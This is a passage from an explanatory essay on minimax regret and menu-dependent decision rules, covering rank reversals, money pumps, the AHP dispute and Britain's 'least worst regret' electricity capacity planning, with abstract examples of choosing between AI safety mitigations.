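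The rule still depends on the menu. At a weight of 0.5, adding a more extreme option that averts 20 points on plain requests and −20 on disguised ones would raise A's score to 10 and leave B's at 7, so the rule would choose B again. Halpern and Leung therefore include the same two limited forms of independence among their ten axioms, one for options that are never strictly best and one for options without uncertainty. They prove that anyone whose choices satisfy these axioms acts as if using this rule with some set of weights.

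If the data come from a stable process, the weights almost surely concentrate on the distributions closest to the true one, so the rule approaches expected utility and added options matter less and less. This happens only when the distributions predict different observations. In the filter test with 200 unsettled attempts, the testers would observe the same thing whether all of those attempts succeeded or the filter stopped them all. However many attempts of the same kind they add, the relative weights of those two states don't change, and an added option can still reverse the developer's choice.

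## Luce and Raiffa's restaurant: when a reversal is reasonable

Learning that an option is available can be useful even if one would never choose it. The standard example comes from a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, which Zalkind (2008) quotes at length in *Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies*. A man in a strange city enters a modest restaurant, where the waiter offers him salmon at $2.50 or steak at $4.00. He would order steak in a first-rate restaurant, but he isn't sure about this one, so he orders salmon. The waiter soon returns to tell him that snails and frog's legs are also available at $4.50 each. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak.

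Luce and Raiffa think this is reasonable. In the diner's experience only good restaurants serve snails and frog's legs, so the steak is now less likely to be bad. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose steak is worth 10 to the diner from a good kitchen and 0 from a poor one, while salmon is worth 6 and 4. Steak then has the higher expected value if the chance of a good kitchen is above 50 percent. The diner starts at 30 percent, and believes that half of good kitchens serve snails but only one in twenty poor ones do. Hearing about the snails raises the chance of a good kitchen to 81 percent, so the diner should switch to steak.

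Luce and Raiffa reply that the independence axioms assume a new option reveals nothing about which state is true. If it does reveal something, the chooser should redefine the states until the connection disappears. In the restaurant, each state would specify both the quality of the kitchen and what it serves. The diner begins with four possible combinations, and the waiter's news rules out two of them. The diner's two orders are therefore choices in different problems, and no axiom requires them to match.

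The story supports minimax regret less than it may seem to. The diner would always take salmon over snails, so the snails are a dominated option. Adding a dominated option never reverses a minimax regret choice if the states stay the same. The diner's switch comes entirely from new information, which an analyst could account for under any of the rules considered so far by changing the states or the ranges.

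### Evidence or arithmetic

One can test whether an added option carries information by announcing it and then withdrawing it. If the waiter came back again to say the snails had run out, the diner would still want steak. The online forum discussion *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* makes the same point with bets. Someone can bet £10 that 1 + 1 = 2, or £30 that the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in 1. The first looks better, because the second has slightly less than a 25 percent chance of winning. Then a third bet is added, paying £20 if 1,019,489 equals 71 × 83 × 173. Few people would write down such a product unless it were correct, so the £30 bet now looks best. One reply observes that anyone who had seen all three bets would pick the £30 bet even if the third were no longer on offer. Independence therefore holds again once the chooser has seen every option.

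A new variant of a mitigation can provide evidence in the same way. Suppose tests of A2, the second version of classifier A, give a clear result for nearly every attempt and show that no classifier of this design can avert more than 60 points of harm. A's range then shrinks from 20–90 to 20–60. Its midpoint falls to 40, below the 50 of the access check B, so the developer should switch to B and stay there even if the supplier withdraws A2. The tests could instead favour A by ruling out the bottom of its range. Even the existence of A2 might be evidence against A, if engineers rarely rebuild a classifier they think works.

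The restaurant story doesn't cover the A2 reversal described earlier, because the developer learned nothing about A or B in that case. Their ranges stayed the same, and if A2 disappeared the developer would go back to A. Real cases will often combine new evidence with the effect of an added option, but a developer can separate the two. The developer first revises the ranges of A and B in light of the new tests and chooses between those two alone, so any switch at this step comes from the evidence. The developer then adds A2 and calculates again, and a switch at this step comes from A2's effect on the regret calculation.

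### Cycles and shortlists

Critics of menu dependence argue that it leads to choices no sensible person would want to make. The usual starting point is the kind of pairwise cycle that Anderson and Zachary warn about. These three mitigations, with known effects in three states, form another one:

| Mitigation | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| y | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 3 | 0 |

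When only x and y are available, x has a maximum regret of 3 (in state 1) and y has a maximum regret of 2 (in state 2), so y beats x. Similarly, z beats y, and x beats z. When all three are available, each has a maximum regret of 3, so they tie.

The cycle matters to any organisation that narrows down a list in stages. If a committee compares x with y first, y beats x and then loses to z. If it starts with y and z, z beats y and then loses to x. If it starts with x and z, x beats z and then loses to y. The mitigation left out of the first round always wins, so whoever chooses the order of comparisons decides the result.

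Independent bounds rule out such cycles, but shortlisting can still change the choice in the A2 case. When A, A2 and B are all available, B has the smallest maximum regret, at 50 against 70 for each classifier. Suppose the developer drops one of the tied classifiers and recalculates. The remaining classifier now has a maximum regret of 40 against B's 50, so the developer would choose it instead. A developer who kept the original figures would still choose B.

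### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades in which someone pays repeatedly and ends up with what they started with. Suppose a developer has x and can swap it for y by giving up f points. The maximum regret is 3 − f for keeping x and 2 + f for swapping, so the developer will swap if f is less than 0.5. The same holds for swapping y for z and z for x. If the developer gives up 0.4 points each time, they have x again after three swaps but are 1.2 points worse off. According to the money pump argument, preferences that lead to this must be irrational.

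Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that this version is weak, because a developer who knows what offers are coming can avoid the loss. Such a developer would see that accepting z leads to paying for x again, and would therefore stop at y. But the book describes another version, the "Upfront Money Pump", that works on people who look ahead. Applied to the three mitigations, it runs as follows. The developer has x and knows that up to three offers will come, each of which ends the series if accepted:

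1. Pay 0.4 points and keep x.
2. Swap x for z.
3. Swap x for y.

At the third offer the developer would swap, because y beats x. The second offer is therefore a choice between z and y, and the developer would choose z. The first offer is then a choice between paying 0.4 to keep x and ending up with z. Since x beats z even after the fee, the developer pays, although refusing all three offers would have kept x for free.

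The A2 reversal involves no cycle of pairs, so this pump doesn't apply to it, but a changing menu can have a similar effect. Suppose each change of mitigation takes 4 points of effort. When A2 comes onto the market, keeping A has a maximum regret of 66 points and moving to B has a maximum regret of 54, so the developer moves to B. When A2 is no longer for sale, keeping B has a maximum regret of 46 and moving back to A has a maximum regret of 44, so the developer moves back. The developer has then used 8 points of effort and is back with A, without having learned anything about any of the three mitigations.

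### When options close

A chooser's own earlier decisions can also remove options. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, show that this can lead to procrastination. A student has an exam in two days and doesn't know whether it will be easy or hard. Studying on both days is worth the effort only if the exam is hard, which is also the only case in which never studying hurts the student. The table uses numbers that meet the paper's conditions.

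| Plan | Payoff if easy | Payoff if hard | Maximum regret on day 1 | Maximum regret on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 9 | 7 | – |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Play both days | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

On the first day the student plans to play now and study tomorrow. By the second day it is too late to study on both days, so the comparison no longer includes that option, which offered 9 points if the exam was hard. Playing again now has the smaller maximum regret, so the student never studies, even though the exam hasn't changed and the student has learned nothing more about it.

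In their earlier paper on weighted regret, Halpern and Leung note that nearly every rule other than maximising expected utility can lead to some inconsistency over time. For example, a maximin ranking can change when new information arrives. But closing an option that the chooser has already rejected never changes a maximin choice, because each option keeps its own worst case. Only under rules that depend on the menu can closing a rejected option change the choice.

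### Describing the choice more fully

The economist Amartya Sen argued that a menu can change what an act means. Someone may leave the last apple in a basket because taking it would be greedy, but happily take one if there are two. Most people would call this good manners, even though the second apple changes the person's choice between an apple and nothing without being taken itself.

Similarly, adding A2 could change what choosing A means. If A is the only classifier available and averts just 20 points, the developer has been unlucky. But if A2 was also available and would have averted 90, a regulator may ask why the developer installed the wrong version. A developer who expects to have to answer that question has a reason to be more wary of A once A2 exists.

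But the developer should then subtract the harm of being blamed from A's score. Subtracting more than 5 points from A's whole range would bring its midpoint below B's and justify the switch without any appeal to regret. In the original example, A's range stayed at 20 to 90 after A2 was added, so there was no such harm. Adding A2 does not make the people whom A protects worse off. Sen's argument therefore applies to the A2 reversal only if the developer can say what has changed about choosing A and roughly how much it matters.

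The philosopher John Broome's defence is to describe outcomes in more detail. Gustafsson discusses someone who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, but who would go mountaineering rather than stay at home. These preferences seem to form a cycle, but staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when it is Rome. If we count these as two different outcomes, the cycle disappears.

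The danger is that if "A when A2 was available" always counts as a different outcome from "A when it wasn't", no pattern of choices could be inconsistent. Gustafsson proposes a limit: two outcomes are the same if a rational person must be indifferent between them. Under this limit, cowardice can make two outcomes different in the holiday example, but the mere list of alternatives can't. Someone who thinks a developer may reasonably care that a better version was for sale, apart from any effect on harm, cost or blame, can use Broome's defence for A2. But someone who cares only about harm averted minus cost can't, because A averts the same harm at the same cost whether or not A2 is available.

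### Distance from the best achievable

Defenders of minimax regret can argue instead that a decision maker should care about the shortfall from the best option. Regret here means that shortfall, not a feeling. If A averts 20 points of harm when A2 would have averted 90, 70 points of avoidable harm have occurred. That harm was unavoidable before A2 existed. On this view, adding A2 makes the developer's possible mistake larger, and a rule designed to limit mistakes should take that into account.

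Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge*, supports this view by questioning why consistency between menus matters at all. He argues that a decision maker wants to do well in the choice they actually face, and that what they would have chosen from a different menu is irrelevant. He accepts only a few requirements as binding on everyone, chiefly that they never choose a dominated option. He answers Chernoff's objection to minimax regret by pointing out that Chernoff relied on intuition and never argued that the rule leads to worse results.

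Manski also shows that choices which look cyclic can be sensible. A farmer has three fields and doesn't know whether the season will favour corn or soy. Each crop earns 2 in a season that favours it and loses 1 otherwise, and a fallow field earns nothing. The first field can take corn or soy, the second can take soy or lie fallow, and the third can take corn or lie fallow. If the farmer plants corn in the first field and soy in the second and leaves the third fallow, the total is 1 in either season. The farmer has then chosen corn over soy, soy over fallow and fallow over corn, but the three choices together spread the risk. The only other plan that guarantees a profit is also cyclic, and the rest could earn nothing or lose money.

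This example is persuasive for the farmer, who makes all three choices at once. It is less helpful to a committee that has only compared mitigations in pairs and will install just one, because a mitigation that won an earlier comparison but was later discarded gives no protection.

Of the defences considered here, only the appeal to distance from the best achievable result directly covers the A2 reversal. It applies even if A2 provides no evidence and doesn't change what choosing A means. But in the state where A2 averts 90, the developer could have achieved 90 only by picking A2, and had no way of knowing that A2 was the better version. Regret compares the developer with someone who knew the true state. One can reasonably ask why doing worse than that person should matter more than the harm that A leaves in place.

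The defence also requires A2 to be a real alternative. If the developer couldn't have installed it in time, or its supplier would never have sold it, then A2 doesn't raise the best result the developer could have achieved and doesn't belong on the menu. Once A2 is no longer for sale, the same argument supports returning to A, so the defence doesn't protect the developer from the costly switching described above.

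### Planning ahead

Manski answers that the money pump describes a "strangely memoriless and myopic" process. Anyone who sees a series of offers coming should treat it as one choice among complete plans. In the upfront version, the plans are to pay and keep x, to take z, to take y, or to refuse everything and keep x without paying. Refusing everything dominates paying, so a developer who chooses among plans will never pay.

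The plan is hard to keep to. Once the developer has refused the first two offers, only x and y remain, and y beats x in a direct comparison. A developer who expects to give in at that point faces the original problem again. Halpern and Leung propose a solution that suits minimax regret particularly well, which is to keep counting options when calculating regret even after they have closed. The figures for x, y and z then stay at 3 each, so the developer has no reason to abandon x. The student's figures stay at 5 for studying on the second day and 7 for playing, so the student studies.

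They prove that this always works if the chooser learns nothing new along the way. They also show that it is necessary. Two problems can be identical from the second step onwards and differ only in an option that has already closed, yet the best initial plans can require different second steps. Someone who ignores closed options must depart from the best plan in one of the two problems. The method can fail when the chooser does learn something. In another of their examples, the student plans to play and then study, learns after the first day whether the exam will be hard or easy, and then prefers to play in either case. Preventing that requires further conditions on the student's beliefs.

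Gustafsson rejects this kind of solution, because what a person could have had earlier is a sunk cost. A rational choice should depend only on what the person can still reach. The book considers several ways of sticking to a plan and finds problems with each:

- Following the plan against one's own preference means knowingly choosing what one likes less.
- Changing one's preferences to fit the plan concedes that the original ones were faulty.
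- Making it impossible to deviate adds an option that the original problem didn't include, and a trader could make that option expensive.
- Caring about the plan for its own sake gives weight to a decision whose reasons may no longer apply.

These objections are stronger against a theory of ideal rationality than against an organisation's procedures. Gustafsson's argument requires rational preferences to be safe in every possible situation, however unlikely. A developer can often bind itself with little effort, for example by publishing its list of options and agreeing to reopen the decision only when new test results arrive. But Gustafsson's point about sunk costs still applies if A2 leaves the market for good. The 70-point shortfall can then no longer happen, and a developer that stays with B does so because of an option it can no longer buy. Staying may be worthwhile to avoid repeated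 switching, but it is hard to justify if no further changes are likely.

Halpern and Leung themselves give reasons for dropping options. Someone choosing a career may find it easiest to discard the obviously bad paths before comparing the rest, and keeping the discarded paths in the calculation would undo that simplification. In the A2 case, though, dropping options and recalculating leads to A, while keeping them leads to B. The developer should therefore choose a method before seeing the figures.

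If a developer has already considered A2, planning ahead prevents it from changing its mind when A2 becomes unavailable. But planning ahead does not explain why that developer should choose B when another developer, with the same evidence about A and B but no knowledge of A2, would choose A.

### The dispute over the Analytic Hierarchy Process

Practitioners have argued since the 1980s about the same problem in Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), the ranking method mentioned earlier. Belton and Gear (1983) showed in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* that adding a copy of the preferred option could push the original out of first place.

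In the standard form of AHP, analysts convert the scores on each criterion into shares that add up to 100 percent, then take a weighted average of the shares. The table shows a simple case of the reversal, in which analysts score two mitigations, P and Q, on three equally weighted criteria and then add an exact copy of Q.

| Criterion | Scores of P and Q | Shares of P and Q | Shares of P and Q with the copy |
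|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking attacks | 1 and 9 | 10.0% and 90.0% | 5.3% and 47.4% |
| Convenience for users | 9 and 1 | 90.0% and 10.0% | 81.8% and 9.1% |
| Low cost | 8 and 9 | 47.1% and 52.9% | 30.8% and 34.6% |
| Average | – | 49.0% and 51.0% | 39.3% and 30.4% |

Q begins slightly ahead of P. Adding a copy of Q removes almost half of Q's large share for blocking attacks, while P keeps most of its large share for convenience, so P moves into first place. As in the A2 case, duplicating the leading option hurts the original. But this reversal is harder to defend, because the copy is exact and nothing is uncertain. Under minimax regret, adding an exact copy doesn't change how the original options rank.

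*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) attributes the problem to how the method combines rescaling with weighting, and avoids it by adjusting the weights when the scores are rescaled. In the example, the total score for blocking attacks rises from 10 to 19 when the copy is added, so each percentage point of that criterion represents nearly twice as much as before. Raising the weight of each of the three criteria in proportion to the rise in its total returns Q to first place.

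Saaty's supporters developed another version, the "ideal" mode, which divides each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the total. Adding an exact copy of an option then leaves the existing ranking unchanged, but adding a different option can still reverse it. Suppose a third mitigation scores 18 for blocking attacks and 1 on each of the other criteria. It comes last, but it halves Q's rating for blocking attacks and puts P ahead of Q. Minimax regret is similar, because an added option can change the ranking of the existing ones only if it sets a new best result in some scenario.

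Supporters of multi-attribute utility theory, a rival scoring method, treated these reversals as a defect, and supporters of AHP replied that the rival method had them too. Others asked why anyone should forbid a method that allows reversals when people sometimes have good reason to change their minds. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues that reversals don't invalidate AHP, but that its users need to identify the situations it suits.

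Zalkind tries to settle the matter by distinguishing justified reversals from unjustified ones. A reversal is justified if the new option gives the decision maker insight into the original options or into what matters. The diner's switch is one example. In another, a buyer compares two products on capacity, attractiveness and safety, then sees a third that is worse in every respect. The third is so unsafe that the buyer decides to give safety more weight, which changes how the first two rank.

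A reversal is unjustified if the method still reverses the ranking after the decision maker has had the chance to reconsider and has changed none of their assessments. Zalkind also thinks people can make unjustified reversals without using any method. In one story, a visitor from space offers someone a choice of two identical-looking boxes, and a second visitor then appears with a third. The person knows nothing about the third box and doesn't take it, but switches from one of the original boxes to the other. They could not have learned anything about the first two boxes from the third.

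The A2 reversal is unjustified by this test, because adding A2 doesn't change the developer's ranges for A and B. Strictly, Zalkind's definition covers only new options that rank below both originals, so it excludes A2, which would beat B in a direct comparison. But the earlier option C, with a range of 0 to 75 points, fits the definition because it loses to both A and B, and adding it still changes the choice from A to B.

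A defender of minimax regret can object that the test is circular. It counts the effects of A and B as assessments, but not how far A might fall short of the alternatives, which is what C and A2 changed. Whether to accept the test therefore depends on whether the developer would cite the size of that shortfall when justifying the decision to someone harmed under the chosen mitigation.

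## Electricity capacity planning in Great Britain: minimax regret in public use

Britain's electricity system operator has used minimax regret, which it calls "least worst regret", since at least 2015 to advise the government on how much generating capacity to secure. The operator was then part of National Grid and is now the National Energy System Operator (NESO). Its advice feeds into auctions in which power stations and other suppliers compete for payments to be available in a given winter. The auctions are held about four years and about one year ahead. Some customers may lose power in a cold winter if the operator recommends too little capacity, while recommending too much makes customers pay for capacity that nobody needs.

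### The calculation for the winter of 2019–20

The operator's 2015 report put both kinds of mistake in pounds. For each possible amount of capacity, the yearly cost was

£17,000 × expected unserved energy in MWh + £49,000 × capacity in MW.

Unserved energy is demand that the system can't meet, and the £17,000 is an estimate of what each megawatt-hour of it costs customers. The £49,000 is the yearly cost of one more megawatt of new capacity. Another megawatt is therefore worth buying if the system would otherwise run short for more than about 2.9 hours a year (49,000/17,000). This is close to the legal reliability standard, which allows an expected shortage of three hours a year.

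The report covered 19 scenarios. Five were major scenarios for how supply and demand might develop, and the other 14 were variants, such as a colder winter or less renewable generation. In each scenario, the total cost falls steeply at first as capacity rises, because unserved energy shrinks roughly exponentially. Past the scenario's best capacity, the cost rises again, by up to £49 million for each extra gigawatt (GW). Subtracting the scenario's lowest cost from the total cost at each capacity gives the regret, a U-shaped curve that touches zero at the best capacity.

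The maximum regret at any capacity is the height of the highest of these 19 curves. As capacity increases, the highest curve is first that of Consumer Power Cold, the scenario with the greatest need, which falls, and then that of Slow Progression Low Demand, which rises. Zachary shows that the maximum regret is smallest where these two curves cross, at 47.8 GW. The report recommended 47.9 GW because it compared only the 19 capacities that would just meet the reliability standard in one of the scenarios.

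At 47.8 GW the other 17 curves all lie below the crossing point, so changing them makes no difference unless one becomes more extreme than the two that cross. National Grid left out one of the five major scenarios because the government had written it and the advice had to be independent. This did not affect the result, since both of the scenarios that determined it were minor variants.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the recommendation depends on the extreme scenarios. Suppose unserved energy halves with each extra gigawatt, and the best capacities in the two extreme scenarios are 45 and 50 GW. Zachary's formula then gives a least worst regret recommendation of 48.2 GW. If the analysts make the high-need scenario more severe, so that its best capacity is 51 GW, the recommendation rises to 48.9 GW, which costs about £37 million more a year. Lowering the best capacity in the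 other scenario from 45 to 44 GW would reduce the recommendation by only about 0.2 GW, because the cost of building too little rises much faster than the cost of building too much.

### Choosing scenarios instead of probabilities

National Grid published a simplified version of its 2016 calculation, which EPRG (2024), an energy policy research group at Cambridge, reproduces in slides. The table gives the regret, in millions of pounds, of four capacities.

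| Scenario | 51 GW | 52.8 GW | 53.8 GW | 55.6 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm weather | 0 | 40 | 82 | 167 |
| Base case | 83 | 0 | 13 | 79 |
| Cold weather | 245 | 22 | 0 | 34 |
| Suppliers fail to deliver 2.8 GW | 1,075 | 262 | 83 | 0 |
| Maximum regret | 1,075 | 262 | 83 | 167 |

The rule selects 53.8 GW, but dropping one scenario can change that choice even when all four capacities remain available. Without the non-delivery scenario, 52.8 GW has the smallest maximum regret, at 40. Without the warm-weather scenario, 55.6 GW has the smallest, at 79, compared with 83 for 53.8 GW. Dropping the base case or the cold winter does not change the choice, although the base case is the operator's central forecast.

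A planner who uses least worst regret doesn't have to say how likely each scenario is, but must decide which unlikely scenarios to include. Leaving a scenario out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, while including it gives it full influence, however improbable it is. Anderson and Zachary conclude that the rule largely replaces the problem of choosing probabilities with that of choosing the extreme scenarios.

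In these two years, the minimax regret choice was consistent with minimising expected cost under plausible probabilities. For 2015, Zachary finds that a planner who minimised expected cost would also choose 47.8 GW if the low-demand extreme had a 68 percent chance and the cold extreme 32 percent. Weighting all 19 scenarios equally gives 48.0 GW, and weighting only the five major ones equally gives 47.7 GW. For 2016, if warm weather, the base case and cold weather are equally likely, 53.8 GW has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of non-delivery is between about 6 and 43 percent. The 2015 results agreed partly because the scenarios were fairly evenly spaced, which might not be true in another year.

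Anderson and Zachary give several reasons why planners still prefer the rule. Some uncertainties depend on political decisions, such as whether homes will switch to hydrogen or to heat pumps, and any probability assigned to these is hard to defend. The planner's decisions also affect the finances of individual firms, so a fixed procedure helps avoid suspicion of favouritism. Slides for a talk at Monash University add that people naturally worry about how a decision will look if they later learn that a better one was available.

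Planners also have reason to prefer minimax regret to maximin because costs that are the same for every option do not affect regret, as column linearity requires. Under maximin, the cost of building a hydrogen network could determine how much generating capacity to secure, even if that cost is the same for every capacity option.

### When the menu already contains every best option

In the capacity problem, the choice of scenarios matters far more than the choice of capacities to compare. Each capacity in the 2016 table is the best possible amount for one of the four scenarios. Adding another, for example 54.5 GW, could not improve on the best result in any scenario, so the regrets of the existing options would stay the same. The new amount could change the choice only if its own maximum regret were the lowest. The limited forms of independence in Milnor's and Stoye's axioms apply in this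 situation.

A July 2026 climate study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026), has the same kind of menu. It combines five projections of population and economic growth, two climate models, two models of the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of climate damage, which gives 100 model structures. The study calculates the best emissions policy for each structure and then tests all 100 policies in all 100 structures. Minimax regret picks a policy that reaches zero emissions in 2050. A policy that maximises average welfare across the 100 structures reaches zero nearly thirty years later, but the study used it only for comparison and left it off the menu. The study checked its result against a higher discount rate and against minimising average regret, but not against a different menu. Adding policies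 could not have changed the ranking of the original 100, since each structure's best policy was already there, but a compromise policy, such as the one that maximises average welfare, might have had a smaller maximum regret than any of them. Dropping a model structure could also change the answer, and the largest regrets came from structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

### When firms propose the options

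The operator has also used least worst regret in its yearly Network Options Assessment, which recommends which transmission network reinforcements to start. The options here are possible sets of projects. Any new project creates new sets, and if one of them does better in some scenario than every existing set, it can change how the existing sets rank.

Anderson and Zachary's Lemma 1 is the earlier result that if an option is strictly the best in at least one scenario, adding a suitably designed option, or decoy, can make it win. The 2016 figures can illustrate the proof, although no real amount of capacity could have the costs the decoy needs. In these figures, 51 GW is the best option in warm weather but has by far the largest maximum regret. The decoy costs £1,100 million less than 51 GW in warm weather. In every other scenario, it costs £1,200 million more than the best capacity.

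| Option | Warm weather | Base case | Cold weather | Non-delivery | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 GW | 1,100 | 83 | 245 | 1,075 | 1,100 |
| 52.8 GW | 1,140 | 0 | 22 | 262 | 1,140 |
| 53.8 GW | 1,182 | 13 | 0 | 83 | 1,182 |
| 55.6 GW | 1,267 | 79 | 34 | 0 | 1,267 |
| Decoy | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The decoy adds £1,100 million to every other option's regret in warm weather. This makes warm weather the worst scenario for all four capacities, and 51 GW has the smallest regret there because it was already the best of them. The decoy must also do badly enough in another scenario that it does not win. The same method works for any option that is strictly the best in some scenario. The decoy must do so well in that scenario that every other option has its largest regret there, and the decoy's own regret must be even larger in a different scenario.

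A decoy with a smaller advantage would be enough to move the choice only from 53.8 to 52.8 GW. It would have to beat 52.8 GW by slightly more than £249 million in the base case and do poorly in the other scenarios.

### A rejected project that blocks another

Anderson and Zachary's Example 4 does not use such extreme figures. It has three possible projects, X, Y and Z, and three scenarios. The projects' benefits add together, so no project makes another more or less useful. The table shows net benefits, converted from the original costs.

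| Projects built | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Maximum regret with Z available | Maximum regret without Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| X | 1 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 3 |
| Y | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | −3 | 2 | 6 | – |
| X and Y | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| X and Z | 1 | −2 | 1 | 5 | – |
| Y and Z | −1 | −1 | 4 | 4 | – |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | – |

The planner builds X and Y if Z is not available. Adding Z as an option leads the planner to build only Y, even though the planner rejects Z.

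The reason lies in scenario C. If Z is not an option, the best result there is a benefit of 2, from building Y alone, and building X and Y falls 1 short of that. If Z is an option, the best result is 4, from building Y and Z. Building X and Y then falls 3 short, while building Y alone falls 2 short, no more than it already did in scenario A.

This matters when different firms own the projects, because the firm behind X loses a contract although nothing about X, Y or the scenarios has changed. A competitor could submit Z just to keep X out. It would only have to persuade the planner that Z has a benefit of more than 1 in scenario C. At 0.9 the planner would build X and Y, and at 1.1 only Y. Since the planner never picks Z, the competitor would never have to deliver it. An operator that uses the rule therefore needs to check the figures for projects it is about to reject as carefully as those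 for projects it is about to approve.

If Z's figures are honest, the operator can use the defence described earlier, that it should care how far its result falls short of the best achievable one. The owner of X could reply that building Y and Z would have been a poor decision in scenario B, and that the operator never seriously considered it.

Judging each project separately would stop Z from affecting X, but it ignores how the projects' risks combine. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, two identical projects each lose 3 in one scenario and gain 4 in the other. Judged separately, each should be built, because building it has a maximum regret of 3 and not building it has a maximum regret of 4. But building both would lose 6 in the first scenario, giving a maximum regret of 6. Building only one has a maximum regret of 4, so a planner who considers the projects together builds one.

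Choosing among projects also makes it harder to see which scenarios matter. When the decision is a single amount, such as capacity, two scenarios determine the answer, and when it is n amounts that can vary continuously, at most n + 1 do. No such limit applies to yes-or-no decisions about projects. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three projects and five scenarios in which the minimax regret choice is to build nothing. Dropping any one of the five scenarios changes that choice, each time to a different set of projects.

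### Comparing options with the median

Anderson and Zachary's first remedy is to compare with the median, as described earlier. Lemma 1 then no longer holds, because a decoy's very good result in one scenario moves the median only slightly, and claiming an even larger saving wouldn't move it further.

In the 2016 figures, median regret also picks 53.8 GW from the four original capacities. That capacity never costs over £21 million more than the median. Adding the decoy from the earlier table still changes the choice, but to 52.8 GW rather than 51 GW. The decoy is so expensive in three scenarios that it raises the median cost there, which makes a low capacity look more acceptable.

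Adding an exact second copy of 51 GW to the menu has the same effect as adding the decoy, without any false promises. Exact copies don't affect ordinary minimax regret, as with the near-copies of safeguards discussed earlier, but a median depends on how many options of each kind there are. A firm could therefore influence the result by submitting several versions of a poor proposal.

A planner who uses the median also no longer guards against large shortfalls from the best option. With projects X, Y and Z, median regret favours building all three, because their combined benefit is never below the median. In scenario B, all three together gain nothing, whereas X and Y alone would have gained 3.

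### Limiting the probabilities

The other remedy limits the probabilities without fixing them. The planner names a few core scenarios, attaches more extreme ones to each, and requires that no extreme scenario be more likely than the core scenario it is attached to. Each option's score is its highest expected regret across all probabilities that satisfy these limits, as in Hayashi's version of minimax regret.

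If the operator had treated the 2016 base case as the core scenario and required only that none of the other three be more likely, the choice would still have been 53.8 GW. For that option, the allowed probabilities that maximise expected regret are one third each for the base case, warm weather and non-delivery, which give £59 million. The maximum is £123 million for 55.6 GW and £131 million for 52.8 GW. However, the base case now affects the scores, and no single extreme scenario can determine one.

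Tighter limits can change the result. If each of the other scenarios is at most a tenth as likely as the base case, 53.8 GW is still chosen, at £24.6 million against £25.2 million for 52.8 GW. If the limit is a twentieth, 52.8 GW is chosen. The operator would then have to justify its choice of limit, and avoiding such arguments was a main reason for using least worst regret. The limits also do not fully prevent decoys, because only exact probabilities guarantee that adding an option never changes the ranking of the others.

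Anderson and Zachary nevertheless consider this an attractive compromise, because more scenarios contribute to the decision. In *Decision making for future energy systems*, a report for the energy regulator Ofgem, Dent, French and Zachary (2020) also recommend an approach built around core scenarios. They wrote it because the move to net-zero emissions by 2050 will require Britain's energy systems to change quickly and handle much more variable supplies.

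Core scenarios make the planner's judgements easier to see. If a planner states that a very cold winter is at most a tenth as likely as an average one, a critic can use weather records to dispute it. The decision to include a cold-winter scenario at all is harder to dispute, even though it may affect the recommendation more.

### What the operator does now

An independent Panel of Technical Experts reviews the operator's capacity report for the government each year. Anderson and Zachary say that their analysis of the two extreme scenarios led the operator to study the question thoroughly in its 2017 report, and that the report's recommendation held up. The panel still expressed concern in 2021 that the two deciding scenarios might be too extreme. The Panel of Technical Experts (2024) warned that critics might see a 6.8 GW target for the year-ahead auction as increasingly risk-averse.

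NESO continued to use least worst regret in 2025 and 2026, but no longer relied on it alone. In 2025 it added 0.4 GW to the rule's result for the auction one year ahead, giving a target of 5.8 GW. The Panel of Technical Experts (2025) accepted this "risk premium" because it kept the level of security consistent with the government's earlier decisions. NESO again added 0.4 GW in 2026, giving a target of 5.0 GW. Its target for the auction four years ahead was 41.4 GW.

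The rule's dependence on extreme scenarios helps to explain why NESO added the premium. NESO now covers more of the uncertainty with statistical simulations around its base case, so it has fewer separate scenarios to compare. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026) attributes the premium to this change. With fewer extreme scenarios, least worst regret led to a lower capacity recommendation than NESO and the government were used to. In these two years NESO added the difference manually, so past decisions determined the level of caution instead of the rule.

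The panel supported the addition but wanted a firmer basis for it. The reliability standard allows three hours of expected shortage a year, but since 2014 the government has secured enough capacity to keep the expected shortage below that. The prices used to calculate the regrets are also more than ten years old. For example, if a new estimate doubled the value of lost load and left the cost of capacity unchanged, the break-even point would fall from 2.9 to 1.4 hours. The panel therefore asked the government to review both the standard and the prices.

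The panel also observed that a blackout would damage the operator's reputation, while customers would pay for any excess capacity. It found no evidence that NESO had substantially exploited its position. But under least worst regret, a cautious operator could raise the target by adding a more severe scenario, without claiming that the scenario was likely.

The panel would prefer a mixture of methods. Analysts would use probability distributions for things they can estimate from data, such as demand, breakdowns and weather, and keep least worst regret or separate stress tests for unusual events, such as a major supplier failing to deliver. In 2026 the panel described progress as slow. NESO had begun to model non-delivery statistically too, and the panel thought the few scenarios still in the regret calculation could be modelled the same way. In its latest recommendation, the panel asks NESO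 to explain how the method will become fully probabilistic and to set clearer criteria for any added premium.

NESO may also replace least worst regret in network planning. In a study of methods for the new national transmission plan it is preparing, NESO accepts that the rule may not be suitable and proposes another tool. In *CSNP*, a note for that work, Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025) point out that least worst regret is a method for a decision made at a single moment, whereas a network planner can delay a project, or start it and reconsider a year later. With any method, the estimates of future costs have to allow for those later decisions.

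## Committing AI compute to safety research before its value is known

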